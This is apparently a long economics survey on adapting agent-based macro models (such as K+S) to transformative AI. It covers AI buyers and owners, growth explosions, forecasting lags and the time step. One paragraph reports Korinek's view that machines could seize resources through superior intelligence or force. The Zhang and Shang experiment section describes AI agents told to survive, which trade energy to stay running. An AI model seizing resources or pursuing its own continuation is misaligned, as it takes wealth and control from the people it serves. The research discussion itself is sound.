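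A model with quarterly steps would miss a 15-minute crash unless the crash left bankruptcies behind, since a quarter contains 8,760 periods of that length. Simulating every minute would catch the crash but multiply the number of steps by about 131,000. Simulating the fast markets separately and passing only their results to the quarterly model would take less computation. Assuming that these markets always settle at a competitive price would take even less, but it would rule out both crashes and collusion in advance.

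### One model behind many firms

Agent-based models rely on the mistakes of separate firms partly cancelling out. Hadfield and Koh warn that this may fail when many firms use copies of the same AI system. The effect is easy to calculate. If n firms of equal size each make forecasts with a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two firms' errors is ρ, the typical error of their average forecast is

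σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 1,000 firms each have a typical error of 10 per cent and their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is 0.3 per cent. With a correlation of 0.1 between the errors, it rises to 3.2 per cent, the same as for about ten independent firms. With perfect correlation it is 10 per cent, the same as in a model with a single firm.

Copies of the same AI system can make different decisions because each has its own customers and accounts. In the Andon Labs experiment, the five businesses that each AI system started sold different things. But businesses started by the same system seem to have shared a style. Four of Claude's five businesses made at least one sale, compared with one of Gemini's and none of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Five businesses per system are too few to estimate the correlation ρ, but a larger experiment could provide an estimate. Until then, a modeller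 should run the simulation with several values of ρ.

### Who owns the firm

Ownership hardly matters in the basic K+S model, which has no dividends. With AI-run firms, someone has to receive the profits and answer for the losses. In the experiments so far, a human-run company fills this role. For the Stockholm café, Andon Labs signed the lease and then handed the business to the AI system, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes.

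Hadfield and Koh discuss two legal arrangements. The law could require every AI system that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. This may be hard to enforce fairly, because courts rarely hold people responsible for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent. Alternatively, an AI system could become a legal person, as a corporation is, with assets of its own that a court could seize.

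Whether owners have limited liability affects which firms enter the simulation. Suppose a copied firm has an even chance of gaining €5,000 or losing €9,000, so that it loses €2,000 on average. An owner liable for all losses wouldn't start it. But an owner who can lose only the €1,000 they put in makes €2,000 on average, while the lenders lose €4,000. Human entrepreneurs have the same incentive, but each new company takes them time and effort. An owner who could start a thousand copies in an afternoon would expect to make €2 million at the lenders' expense, until the lenders noticed and raised their rates. If all the copies made the same mistake, the banks that lent to them would also take the losses at once.

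## AI systems as buyers and owners

AI-run firms still need customers, and some could be AI systems. Whether these AI buyers add demand to a model depends on whose money they spend. An AI system can shop for a person with that person's money, buy compute and energy for a firm, or spend its own income on its own goals.

### Shopping with someone else's money

OpenAI's Dots are personal assistants that look for ways to help before their users ask. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks earlier is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, requests a refund.

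Since November 2026, Dots have also been able to buy things. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) explains that a digital wallet gives the Dot a payment token in place of the user's card details. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase, for example with a fingerprint. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended the wallet from Pro to Plus subscribers in the United States on 2 December. Users may eventually approve fewer purchases individually. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a plan to let them set spending caps and restrict merchants instead.

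All of this money comes out of the user's income. The $300 refund gives a household $300 more to spend and the shop $300 less. A modeller can therefore keep the household's consumption rule and change only how it chooses suppliers. In K+S, customers gradually move to cheaper firms. Software that compares every price would speed this up, though Steele notes that some retailers ban AI shoppers. Faster switching could have large effects, because the intensity of competition influenced unemployment more than any other parameter in the sensitivity analysis by Dosi and colleagues.

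### Which purchases add a buyer

An AI system that manages a firm buys on the firm's behalf. Suppose a bakery sells €100 of bread, and its AI manager buys €10 of electricity and compute to make it. National accounts record the bread as final spending and the electricity and compute as intermediate purchases. The price of the bread already includes their cost, so adding them to final spending would count them twice. If the manager buys a server that will last for years, the purchase is investment, which counts as final spending. Firms made such investments long before AI managed any of them, and most macroeconomic models already have a rule for investment.

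An AI system would be a new kind of final buyer only if it had its own income. The table below uses the earlier economy with 100 units of income and a labour share of 60 per cent, in which households consume 85 per cent of their wages and 35 per cent of their capital income. In the last column, 10 units of capital income go to AI systems instead of people, and the AI systems spend it all.

| | No AI buyers | AI shops for people | AI buys for firms | AI spends its own income |
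|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of people | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Income of AI systems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Consumption by people | 65 | 65, some of it through AI | 65 | 61.5 |
| Purchases by AI systems for their own ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Output left for firms and the government to buy | 35 | 35 | 35, including any machines that AI orders | 28.5 |

Even in the last column, the 10 units of AI spending reduce the remainder by only 6.5, because people would have spent 3.5 of those units themselves. If automation cuts the labour share to 5 per cent and firms and the government still buy 35 units, 27.5 units have no buyer. To close that gap, AI systems would have to receive about 42 of the 95 units of capital income and spend all of it.

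### An economy without human customers

The economist Anton Korinek has argued since 2018 that an economy could do without human customers altogether. Economists usually treat people as agents who work and consume, and machines as objects in which firms invest. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes both in the same way. People and machines use up resources, supply work, and multiply if they get more than they need for their own upkeep. In his simplest example, either can do the work:

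output = T^α × (people's productivity × number of people + machines' productivity × number of machines)^(1−α)

Here T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy, and α determines how much output depends on it. Suppose T is 100, α is one half and people's work adds almost nothing. Each machine does one unit of work and needs one unit of output for upkeep. Output is then 10 times the square root of the number of machines.

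If the machines own the fixed resource, 25 of them produce 50 units, use 25 for upkeep and put the other 25 into building more machines. Growth stops at 100 machines, which produce 100 units and use them all for upkeep. All output is sold even though nobody buys consumer goods. If people own the resource and the technology is the same, they do best with only 25 machines, because any further machine would add less output than its upkeep requires. People then receive the 25 units left after upkeep.

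Korinek also asks what happens to people as machines keep getting more productive. In his model their number falls towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- Machines have no property rights, so people keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep.
- The fixed resources needed to make people's goods have no value to machines.
- Machines depend on some good that only human labour can help to produce.

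Transformative AI would remove the need for human labour, while people and machines would both need energy and land. People's survival in this model would therefore depend on property rights. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) adds that machines could gain control of resources legally, for instance by saving more patiently than people, or could do so through superior intelligence or force. They wouldn't need to be conscious to do this, since computer viruses already take resources without being conscious.

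Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, applies the idea to the US national accounts for 2018. He assigns consumption, 68 per cent of GDP, to people and investment, 18 per cent, to machines, and treats government spending as shared between them. He thinks the 18 per cent severely understates what machines absorb, because companies record most spending on AI as intermediate purchases. The bakery example shows why such spending is hard to see in GDP. But investment also includes new houses, and most of the machines that firms bought in 2018 served human customers, so the 18 per cent figure is a poor measure of how much machines use for their own ends.

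Korinek estimates that the machine economy grew at double-digit rates for a decade while the human economy almost stagnated, according to the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. He regards companies such as Google and Facebook as the most tangible examples of artificially intelligent agents, so his estimate may reflect the growth of technology companies more than that of AI systems acting for themselves.

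Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call Martin Ford's argument that an economy needs people with wages to buy its output a fallacy. They argue that output needs a buyer, but the buyer doesn't have to be a person, and people can pay with income other than wages. The economy could replace farms with data centers and invest everything it produced. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) also concludes that demand in an economy without humans would consist almost entirely of firms' investment.

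This argument convincingly answers the claim that a machine economy is impossible, but it is much weaker as a forecast of what would happen if people lost their incomes. Someone would have to order server farms while consumer businesses such as bakeries were closing, and a firm that invests according to its recent sales wouldn't do it. The K+S model couldn't represent an established machine economy either, because its machines are not used to build other machines.

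### If people still own the machines

One objection to treating AI systems as buyers and owners is that they are themselves property. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) classifies advanced AI as capital because a firm owns and maintains it and pays it no wage. The firm keeps whatever the AI earns. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes to keep this principle in tax law by denying machines legal personhood and taxing the companies that benefit from them. Dots fit this pattern because they pay with their users' cards.

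If the objection is right, a modeller who gives AI systems an income is adding households that don't exist. Giving AI systems an income also risks double counting. If the program credits the same €100 of profit to both an AI system and its shareholders, it creates €100 from nothing, and the model is no longer stock-flow consistent.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that if a few people who already have nearly everything they want owned the whole AI industry and reinvested almost all of its returns, their legal ownership would make little difference to what the economy produced. They model both this case and the case of AI systems that pursue their own goals as a single AI entity that owns all capital. Each year the entity spends a fixed fraction of its resources on its own ends. The government taxes what remains and gives the proceeds to people, and the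 rest becomes new capital.

For example, suppose 100 units of capital yield 125 units of resources, including the capital that hasn't worn out. The AI entity spends 4 per cent of these resources, or 5 units. A 4 per cent tax on the remaining 120 gives people 4.8 units, and the other 115.2 become next year's capital. People receive less than 4 per cent of the resources, but because capital grows by 15 per cent a year, their consumption roughly quadruples in ten years. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate for people equals the rate at which they discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at around 4 per cent. In one of Korinek and Lockwood's examples, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent if people are less willing to wait for future consumption.

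The model never runs short of customers, but only because its equations, like Wossnig's, turn everything that nobody spends into capital.

Competition might also reduce what human owners receive. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* argues that paying profits to people would probably be unstable in a competitive economy. Suppose two firms start at the same size and each earn 20 per cent a year on their capital. The first pays half its profit to its owners, while the second reinvests everything. After 20 years, the second is nearly six times as large as the first. But its shareholders could still sell their shares or demand a dividend, if they controlled the firm.

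The reply therefore works better for spending than for control of wealth. Human owners who barely consume can later decide to spend more, or leave their wealth to heirs who will. An AI system that controlled its own money might do neither. A modeller can represent owners who barely consume by lowering the share of income that owners spend and raising the share that firms reinvest. The model needs a separate AI buyer only if AI systems in the scenario can legally hold property or can in practice withhold income from their owners.

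### A town run by language models

Two experiments from 2026 let AI systems decide what to do with money or something like it. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) used language models to control 100 simulated residents of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The residents work shifts, buy food and pay each other, and some own businesses and can set prices and wages. Each time step represents an hour. The program tracks every rupee, and money enters or leaves the simulation only through tourists and a government account. Regmi and colleagues analysed 91 runs, most of them two simulated weeks long.

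In nine runs, 20 randomly chosen residents each received 5,000 rupees, about a fifth of a typical resident's wealth. Nearly two weeks later, 96.7 per cent of the money was unspent. The recipients had each bought only 200 rupees' worth more than the other residents, or 4 per cent of the grant, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

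Money from tourists didn't circulate much either. When tourists arrived at 12 times the lowest rate Regmi and colleagues tested, business revenue was 4.6 times as high but wages were only 3 per cent higher, so wages fell from 90 to 20 per cent of revenue. Owners rarely used the action for changing a price, and changed about 0.3 per cent of the prices on their menus.

The results depended strongly on the language model. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b in a separate comparison, median wealth fell by 23 per cent, and 62 per cent more residents moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution. gpt-oss-20b also failed at economic actions about twice as often, so the two models may have differed in competence as well as in their willingness to spend. Removing the residents' memory had no detectable effect, although a modest effect could easily go undetected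 in six matched pairs of runs.

The cash grant results do not establish that AI systems are natural savers. Regmi and colleagues tested the grants only with Qwen. Food is the only thing residents can buy among the actions the paper names, so a resident who has eaten has little use for another 5,000 rupees. Spending might also look different over a longer period, since the correlation between residents' starting and final wealth was 0.96 after two weeks but 0.75 in the only run that lasted 26 weeks. Finally, the language models were playing townspeople, so what they bought is weak evidence about what an AI system would buy for itself.

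### Paying to stay switched on

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) comes closer to representing AI systems that spend on their own behalf. The experiment places six AI systems at a time in a small world where they need energy to keep running. Each system starts with 38 units, uses 3 units a day plus 0.08 for every call to its language model, and drops out when it reaches zero. The group can gain more energy by solving up to three cybersecurity tasks a day, which yield 14, 22 and 34 units. The systems can also send messages, hold elections and give each other energy, but Zhang and Shang don't tell them how to trade or cooperate. The experiment covers 24 worlds of 25 days each, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek, plus one extra world without tasks.

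In the world without tasks, the AI systems exchanged 83 messages but no energy. In the 12 main worlds with tasks, they made 86 transfers totalling 135 units, about a seventh of the energy that the tasks produced. Thirty of these transfers helped a system survive its next daily charge, which it couldn't have met otherwise. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers.

Zhang and Shang then made energy symbolic in four other worlds, where the systems could still see and transfer their balances but did not drop out at zero. Transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to 1, though the systems kept competing for tasks and made 36 promises of access to them. When Zhang and Shang instead removed the instruction to survive but kept the energy charges, the systems continued to make transfers and help those close to zero. The consequences of running out of energy seem to have mattered more than the wording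 of the prompt.

In half of the main worlds, the winner of an election assigned the tasks, and in the other half the program assigned them at random and the winner had only a title. Letting the winner assign tasks raised an index of inequality in task access and energy by 0.085. This is a reason for modellers to record who can allocate a resource as well as who legally owns it.

None of the main worlds was a working machine economy. At the published charges, the systems used about four times as much energy as they earned, and their starting balances covered most of the difference. The available tasks were worth 70 units a day, and six systems needed about 29 units a day to run, so a more capable or better organised group could have supported itself. Even then, its income would have come from tasks that Zhang and Shang supplied and rewarded, not from selling to other AI systems.

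### Spending rules for an AI buyer

Neither experiment gives a modeller a consumption rule to copy. Zhang and Shang set the energy charges themselves, so most of the spending in their worlds follows from their design. The experiments do suggest a sensible order of payments. An AI buyer should pay for its compute and energy first, and leave the simulation if it can't. It can then divide any surplus between its own goals, new capital and an idle balance.

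Whether AI buyers increase or reduce demand could depend on how they divide the surplus. In the earlier table, AI systems spent all of their 10 units. If they spent only 4 per cent, like the residents of the simulated town, they would buy 0.4 units and leave 38.1 for firms and the government to buy. Without AI buyers, only 35 units would be left, because the human owners would spend 35 per cent of the same income. But if the AI systems invested the other 9.6 units themselves, as Korinek and Lockwood's AI entity would, they would buy as much as in the table.

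A modeller should run the simulation with AI buyers spending from a few per cent to 100 per cent of their income, and specify separately how much of the unspent income is invested. It would also make sense to vary the spending rate between AI buyers, since changing the language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues compared.

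## Very fast growth in AI capability and output

If the owners of an automated economy, human or AI, invest most of its income, it could grow faster than any economy has. Growth theorists have studied how this might happen when machines build more machines, AI does research, or rising income pays for more compute. Agent-based models lack most of these feedbacks, and many of their rules assume that next quarter will look much like this one.

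### Machines that build machines

Today an economy can't grow for long just by adding machines, because it runs short of people to work with them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show what happens when machines can replace people completely:

output = A × number of machines + B × number of workers

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The stock of machines then grows at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of workers:

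growth of the machine stock = share of output reinvested × A − share of machines that wear out

Once workers' contribution is negligible, the stock of machines grows by 19 per cent a year if each machine can build 0.4 machines a year, owners reinvest 60 per cent of output and 5 per cent of machines wear out annually. If each machine can build twice as many, growth rises to 43 per cent. Growth can therefore be very fast even if machines don't improve, and it accelerates if they do.

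The key condition for a growth explosion is an elasticity of substitution between machines and labour above one. Trammell and Korinek put its current value at or below one and find no sign of a growth explosion in recent economic data.

A common objection is that land, energy or minerals would run short. Trammell and Korinek reply with a formula for an economy in which natural resources receive a fixed share of income and machines do all the work:

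long-run growth = growth of technology ÷ share of natural resources

Less than 5 per cent of income goes to natural resources today. If their share is 5 per cent after automation and technology improves by 1 per cent a year, output grows by 20 per cent a year. Before automation, when about a third of income goes to machines, the same technical progress raises output by only 1.5 per cent a year.

The reply is stronger for the distant future than for the next few years. If the resource share were 20 per cent, the formula would give growth of 5 per cent. Trammell and Korinek also note that other inputs replace energy poorly over short periods but much better over long ones. A very fast transition would leave little time for this, so energy could hold back growth even if plenty of sunlight could eventually be captured.

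### AI that does research

Research can speed up growth too, but new ideas tend to become harder to find. A standard equation includes both effects:

growth of technology = constant × researchers^λ ÷ technology^β

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ is about a third of β. If λ is 1 and β is 3, doubling the number of researchers makes technology improve twice as fast. But once technology is twice as good, the same number of researchers improves it only an eighth as fast.

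If AI takes over research while production still needs people, λ must be at least as large as β for progress to sustain itself. Bloom's estimate is far below that. AI could still cause a long burst of faster progress by adding so many researchers. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, which is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of those chips has been doubling every ten months.

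The outlook also depends on which part of the economy a modeller looks at. For computer chips, λ may be about five times β, and for software the ratio also seems to be above one. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 per cent chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress. The figure is 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These figures are judgements, not statistical estimates.

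Millions of virtual researchers may not speed up research in proportion to their number. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard growth models, every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. In practice, some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Trammell and Korinek add that research may need information from real economic activity, which grows only as fast as the economy.

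Jones (2026) argues more broadly in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the vast majority of "weak links", the steps in a process that still need people, must disappear before growth accelerates. For example, if a new drug takes eight years of analysis and two years of clinical trials, AI that does the analysis instantly makes the project five times as fast. Further improvements in analysis make it no faster, because the trials still take two years.

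### Income reinvested in compute

In Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, compute can do all work, including research, and the economy eventually automates every task that would otherwise limit growth. Without research, output grows at the same rate as compute. With research,

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows by 25 per cent a year and β is 3, output grows by 33 per cent a year. This growth is extremely fast, but it doesn't accelerate. However, Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a constant rate regardless of the economy's income. If a richer economy buys more compute, growth can accelerate.

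Trammell and Korinek's version of the feedback works in steps. A 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output by 1 per cent. Some of the extra output pays for more machines, which raise output again. If machines receive 40 per cent of income, the total gain is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 1.67 per cent. Research that runs on machines expands by the same percentage. With λ at 1 and β at 3, this is too little to offset the 3 per cent by which ideas become harder to find. If machines receive 95 per cent of income, research expands by 20 per cent and progress accelerates. The general condition is

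λ ÷ (1 − machines' share of income) > β

With these values, the threshold is a machine share of two-thirds. If λ is larger than β, as the estimates for software suggest, any machine share is enough. Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is therefore about whether AI progress will resemble past research in software or in the economy as a whole.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the argument to many sectors whose research helps the others. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors produces a singularity within six years, meaning a date at which the equations give infinite output. This happens because each doubling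 takes less time than the one before. For example, if successive doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, and so on, infinitely many fit into 16 years. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the date is better read as the point by which something missing from the equations must have slowed growth.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. This answers the weak-link objection only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly, which is the point in dispute.

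### From compute to output in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects these feedbacks in one simulation. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and it works in a loop:

1. The economy invests in chips, chip factories and data centres, and in research on hardware and software.
2. This investment produces "effective compute", which counts both the amount of computation and the efficiency of the software. If the amount doubles and the software needs half as much for the same result, effective compute quadruples.
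3. Some of the effective compute trains AI systems, which determines the tasks they can do. The rest runs them, which determines how much work they do.
4. Automation raises output, and the economy reinvests part of the gain in AI.

In *GATE*, expanding compute or other capital quickly costs extra. Users can also add limits on energy or a resource in fixed supply. The model offers two extremes for displaced workers: either they all move smoothly to the remaining human tasks, or they all leave the labour force for good.

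*GATE* has no competing firms. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy, chooses all investment to give one representative household the best possible consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner foresees the future perfectly. One optional version makes the planner uncertain about how much compute is needed for automation, and another makes the planner undervalue research. The model leaves out shortages of training data and all technical progress unrelated to AI. It is good for exploring how fast investment could pay off, but it can't show firms misjudging demand or lenders panicking.

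### What "fast" could mean by 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) quantify fast growth in the near future. Their model of the US economy, published by the Anthropic Institute, has three scenarios that run to the start of 2030 and differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it helps and how easily displaced workers find new jobs. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

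| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI performs | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
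| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, people do most of the work. Growth of 15.4 per cent comes mainly from AI taking over tasks very quickly, so it doesn't require near-total automation. Machines' share of income is 55 per cent, below the two-thirds threshold in the earlier example. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, the median answers corresponded roughly to the substantial scenario.

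In these scenarios, the research budget is a share of GDP, so a GDP 32 per cent higher pays for 32 per cent more research. This raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, because discoveries take decades to accumulate. But Korinek and colleagues set AI's progress in advance, so research can't improve AI itself, and they describe their estimate of the research effect as a likely lower bound.

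Anton Korinek is also a co-author of the paper that finds a possible singularity within six years. The two results differ because the models include different things, not because they come from rival schools of economics. The scenarios also exclude rapid progress in robotics and slumps caused by weak demand, and they treat compute like any other capital.

None of these growth models is agent-based. Their equations describe whole sectors or large groups of identical workers, and the models usually assume that markets or a planner use resources efficiently. They are useful to agent-based modellers mainly as a source of feedbacks to include.

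### Which feedbacks the agent-based models lack

K+S lacks all three feedbacks because people build its machines and do its research, and no firm buys compute. Even if research cost nothing, the model's limits on the number and size of discoveries would soon cap growth. In this respect K+S resembles the growth models in which extra researchers eventually stop helping.

K+S also leaves out a mechanism that could slow growth. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which firms do research only for the profits they can earn before a competitor overtakes them. If progress becomes too fast, those profits don't last long enough to pay for the research. In K+S, machine makers spend the same share of their sales on research no matter how soon their inventions become obsolete.

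Wossnig's model includes reinvestment, but its growth eventually stops because automation never reaches 100 per cent. In Bordot and Lorentz's model, research still depends on human engineers.

A modeller could add the missing feedbacks, for instance with a separate compute sector. The simulated firms would then have to forecast, invest and set wages using rules that economists designed for a much slower-moving economy.

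### When last quarter is a poor guide

In the simplest K+S rule, a firm expects to sell as much as it did last period. If a period is a quarter and demand grows by 2 per cent a year, actual demand exceeds the forecast by 0.5 per cent. At 30 per cent annual growth the gap is 6.8 per cent, and if demand doubles every year it is 19 per cent.

K+S firms have some protection against fast growth in demand because they try to keep a reserve of unsold goods. In the published 2010 settings, the reserve is 10 per cent of expected demand. A firm that sold 100 units last quarter expects to sell 100 again, so it aims to have 110 available. If demand grows 30 per cent a year, customers want about 107, and the firm can serve them all. If demand doubles every year, they want about 119, and about one customer in 13 gets nothing. The reserve is too small once annual growth exceeds 46 per cent.

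Firms in the multi-sector version usually average their sales over the last four periods, which makes the forecast even more out of date:

| Annual growth of demand | Excess over last quarter's sales | Excess over the four-quarter average |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 15.4% (extreme scenario) | 3.6% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 6.8% | 17.5% |
| 100% | 19% | 51% |

With the same 10 per cent reserve, firms in the extreme scenario would sell almost all their stock every quarter. If growth were faster still, they would run out, and forecasts based on sales would miss the customers they turned away. If every firm produces 10 per cent more than its average sales over the previous four quarters, total sales can't grow by more than about 17 per cent a year, however strong demand is or however good the machines are. A modeller who saw growth level off at that rate might mistake the effect of the forecasting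 rule for an economic bottleneck.

Firms that follow trends forecast demand better while growth is steady. Under the trend-following rules in the K+S variant with five ways of forecasting, at 30 per cent annual growth, a weak trend-follower underestimates demand by about 4 per cent and a strong one overestimates it by about 1 per cent. The strong trend-follower makes a bigger mistake when growth stops, because it expects 8 per cent more sales than it gets and may already have ordered machines to produce the extra goods.

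### Orders that arrive too late

Delivery delays make forecast errors more costly. A K+S firm orders machines based on last quarter's sales and receives them next quarter. By then, after two quarters of growth, demand is 1 per cent higher if it grows at 2 per cent a year, 14 per cent higher at 30 per cent a year, and 41 per cent higher if it doubles every year.

Korinek and colleagues describe compute as capital that the industry can build in a year or two, though some equipment takes much longer. If demand doubles every year, a company that wants enough compute in two years has to order four times what it needs today. If demand stops growing the day after it places the order, three-quarters of the new capacity will have no customers. A planner with perfect foresight would never make this mistake, but agent-based models are well suited to studying it because they can follow its effects from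 the company to its suppliers and banks.

The fixed lifetime of machines affects how badly such a mistake would hurt the rest of the economy. K+S firms scrap every machine after 20 periods, which is five years if a period is a quarter. If the number of machines grows in line with output and firms don't scrap any early, the share of orders that replace old machines is:

share of orders that are replacements = 1 ÷ (1 + annual growth)^5

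This makes replacement 91 per cent of machine orders at 2 per cent growth, 27 per cent at 30 per cent growth and 3 per cent if output doubles every year. When sales stop rising, only replacement orders continue. Machine makers would therefore lose 9 per cent of their orders at the end of a 2 per cent expansion and 97 per cent at the end of annual doubling, so the end of very fast growth could by itself cause a severe slump.

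In practice, firms would replace many machines before they wore out. The three-period payback rule in K+S allows this but ignores the benefit of waiting. If machines improve by 19 per cent every quarter, a firm might do better to keep its old machine for another quarter. If every firm waited, machine makers would lose sales.

### Wages that follow the wrong target

In the Fordist version of K+S, wages rise one-for-one with average productivity. This roughly matches a growth model with a constant labour share, but not what happens under rapid automation. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP is 32.4 per cent higher than without AI, while the average wage is only 9.7 per cent higher. Under the Fordist rule, wages would rise at least as much as GDP, which would put them about a fifth above the scenario's level.

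A single average also hides large differences between workers. In the same scenario, wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs are 33.6 per cent higher. Restrepo's analysis suggests that how wages change depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but the software isn't ready, wages for a skill can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that requires it. A rule that follows average productivity would not capture this drop.

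The speed at which wages adjust also matters. Korinek and colleagues assume that wages in office and professional jobs move halfway each year towards the level at which everyone would find work. If that level falls steadily, wages end up about 1.4 years behind it. When it falls by 1 per cent a year, wages are about 1.4 per cent too high, which few firms would notice. When it falls by 10 per cent a year, wages are about 14 per cent too high, and firms lay people off.

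Slow wage growth has a different effect in K+S, because firms base their prices on labour costs. If productivity doubles in a year and wages don't change, prices halve. Firms whose output has also doubled can still manage their loan repayments, but repayment becomes much harder for firms whose output has grown less. A firm that borrows €100 at 4 per cent interest owes €104 a year later, and at the new prices it has to sell more than twice as many goods to raise the money.

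### How long is a period?

Many of these results depend on how much time a period represents. In the 2010 K+S simulations, output grows by 2.54 per cent per period. This is ordinary growth if a period is a year, but it amounts to 10.6 per cent a year if a period is a quarter, and output doubles every year if a period is 13 days. A modeller could therefore make growth in a K+S economy look explosive by assuming that each period represents less time, without changing the program.

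Under the other rules, firms would then receive new machines within about two weeks, scrap them after nine months, and replace an old machine only if the new one paid for itself in 40 days. Relabelling the periods makes sense only if everything in the economy speeds up together, and some things clearly wouldn't. According to Korinek and colleagues, employers typically reset base wages about once a year, which would be every 28 of these short periods. A data centre that took two years to build would take about 55 periods.

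A better method is to fix each delay in calendar time and then choose a time step short enough for the fastest decisions. With weekly steps, a firm that reviews its plans every week underestimates demand by only 1.3 per cent even if output doubles every year. AI managers could easily plan this often, which would solve most of the forecasting problem, but power stations would take just as long to build.

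Changing the time step also means converting every rule stated in periods. A one-quarter delivery delay becomes 13 weeks, and a 20-quarter machine life becomes 260 weeks. The discovery rule needs particular care because K+S firms can make at most one discovery per period. A firm that spends an innovation budget of 5 in one quarter averages 0.78 discoveries, but if it spreads the same money over 13 weekly steps, it averages 1.42. Unless the modeller corrects for this, technology will improve faster just because the steps are shorter.

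## What a model of transformative AI would have to contain

A shorter time step would help K+S firms keep up with very fast growth, but they would still need a worker for every machine. To represent transformative AI, the model would need nine new parts.

| New part | Main variable | What it replaces in the basic K+S model |
|---|---|---|
| Production without labour | Tasks that each firm automates | A worker for every machine |
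| Prices based on all costs | Compute, energy and machine costs per unit | Wages plus a mark-up |
| Compute and energy sector | Capacity in each period | Machines made by labour alone |
| AI research | Compute spent on research | Human researchers, with at most one discovery per period |
| Several kinds of firm | Number of firms of each kind | One new firm for every failed one |
| Ownership ledger | Each owner's AI, machines and land | Firms that keep their profits |
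| Spending from capital income | Share spent of each kind of income | Households that spend all their wages and benefits |
| Mobile tax base | Profits and wealth that the government can reach | A flat tax on whatever firms earn |
| Shorter time step | Calendar length of a period | One period for every kind of decision |

Economists have already built a version of almost every part, but in separate models.

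### Production and costs

Output per worker can't describe a firm with no workers. A modeller can instead record hours per unit of output, which can fall to zero:

hours of human work = output × hours per unit for the tasks that people still do

compute needed = output × compute per unit for the tasks that software does

The wage rule would also have to change, because it ties wages to average output per worker. Wages could instead depend on how many people apply for each job.

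*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole economy. Its production equation combines physical capital, human labour and "artificial labour", which does human work but which people can own and accumulate like machines. The equation averages the two kinds of labour, giving artificial labour more weight as the automated share rises.

Prices then have to cover more than wages. The climate version of K+S, by Lamperti, Dosi and colleagues (2017), in *Faraway, so Close*, already adds energy to a firm's costs:

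unit cost = wage ÷ output per worker + energy price ÷ output per unit of energy

A model of transformative AI would add compute and machine wear to the cost of producing each unit. Suppose a unit needs €0.50 of labour, €4 of compute, €1.50 of energy and €4 of machine wear, for a total cost of €10. With a 20 per cent mark-up, it sells for €12. Wages are then only about 4 per cent of the price, even though the mark-up is not extreme.

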